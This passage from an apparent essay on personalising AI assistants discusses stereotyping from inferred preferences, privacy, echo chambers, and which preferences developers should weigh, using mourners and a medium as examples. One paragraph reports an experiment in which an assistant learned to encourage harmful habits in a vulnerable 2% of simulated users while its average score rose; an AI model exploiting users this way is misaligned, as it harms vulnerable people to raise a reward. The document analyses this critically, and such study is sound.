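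Disagreement in the training data did little to protect the default. The researchers simulated disagreement by reversing the preferred answer on some training questions. With a weak KL penalty, a model trained on a 75:25 split chose the majority's side on 93% of new questions, compared with 92% when the labels were unanimous. A model trained on a 55:45 split did so on 70%.

### Limits on serving a preference

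Guessing what people want can lead to stereotyping. Suppose the assistant gives the religious reply to anyone whose name suggests a religious family, and 40% of the mourners who want that reply have such names, as do 20% of those who don't. Of 100 mourners, 26 would get the religious reply, including 14 who don't want it. The average score would be 0.68, compared with 0.70 if the assistant ignored names.

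With a better cue, shared by only 10% of the mourners who don't want a religious reply, the average would rise to 0.75. Even then, seven of the 19 people who got a religious reply would not want it, and 18 of the 30 who wanted one would not get it. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can hide differences between the people in them. For example, a devout Catholic whose child has died may be furious with God and want no mention of him.

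Users' stated preferences are much better evidence of what they want than their names, so an assistant should usually rely on those preferences and ask when the answer matters. Some questions, such as "Are you religious?", can feel intrusive. Users can accept or ignore an offer such as "I can also talk about this from a faith perspective" without describing themselves.

Personalising also creates a privacy problem. To remember which reply someone prefers, a company may have to record that they are religious and recently bereaved, which could harm or embarrass them if an employer or relative found out. An inference can be worse than a stated preference, because the user may not know it exists and so can't correct it. A combined reply avoids the problem because it requires no personal information. Using a preference only in the current conversation avoids much of the risk, but the user may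 have to explain themselves again next time.

The risk of an echo chamber depends on what the assistant adapts. A condolence adapted to a mourner's religion doesn't hide anything the mourner needs to know. But if residents who ask about a city-centre car ban get only arguments for the side they already favour, they may be pleased with the answers without learning why others disagree. An assistant can adapt its examples, tone and level of detail to each person and still give everyone the same evidence and the main objections. A one-sided answer is fine if a student asks for the strongest case against the ban for a debate, because she knows it is one-sided.

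An assistant that can recognise different users can also use that ability against them, as in the experiment where one learned to encourage harmful habits in the exploitable 2% of simulated users. The average score can rise even when this happens. If 98% of users gain 0.5 points each and 2% lose 10 each, the average gain is 0.29. A developer would have to check outcomes separately for people who may be vulnerable, and shouldn't let the assistant adapt to whatever keeps them clicking.

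Combined replies and random mixes don't single anyone out, but they can still include views that an assistant shouldn't promote. Sorensen and colleagues accept that developers may need to rule out some perspectives, such as hate speech. Otherwise, under a worst-off criterion, a group that wanted help harassing people could have the lowest score as long as the assistant refused, and training would keep pushing the assistant to help. Developers therefore have to decide which preferences count before weighing them, and they need to consider people outside the conversation, who will never give feedback.

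Preferences that rest on a mistake need different treatment. Someone who wants to hear that antibiotics cure colds presumably wants to get well, so correcting them helps more than agreeing. A wish for religious comfort doesn't rest on this kind of mistake.

Some requests contain both kinds of preference. A widow might ask for comfort in the language of her faith and then ask whether to pay a medium £2,000 for a message from her husband. An assistant can respect her beliefs about death, but it should still tell her that there is no good evidence that mediums can contact the dead and that some exploit grieving people.
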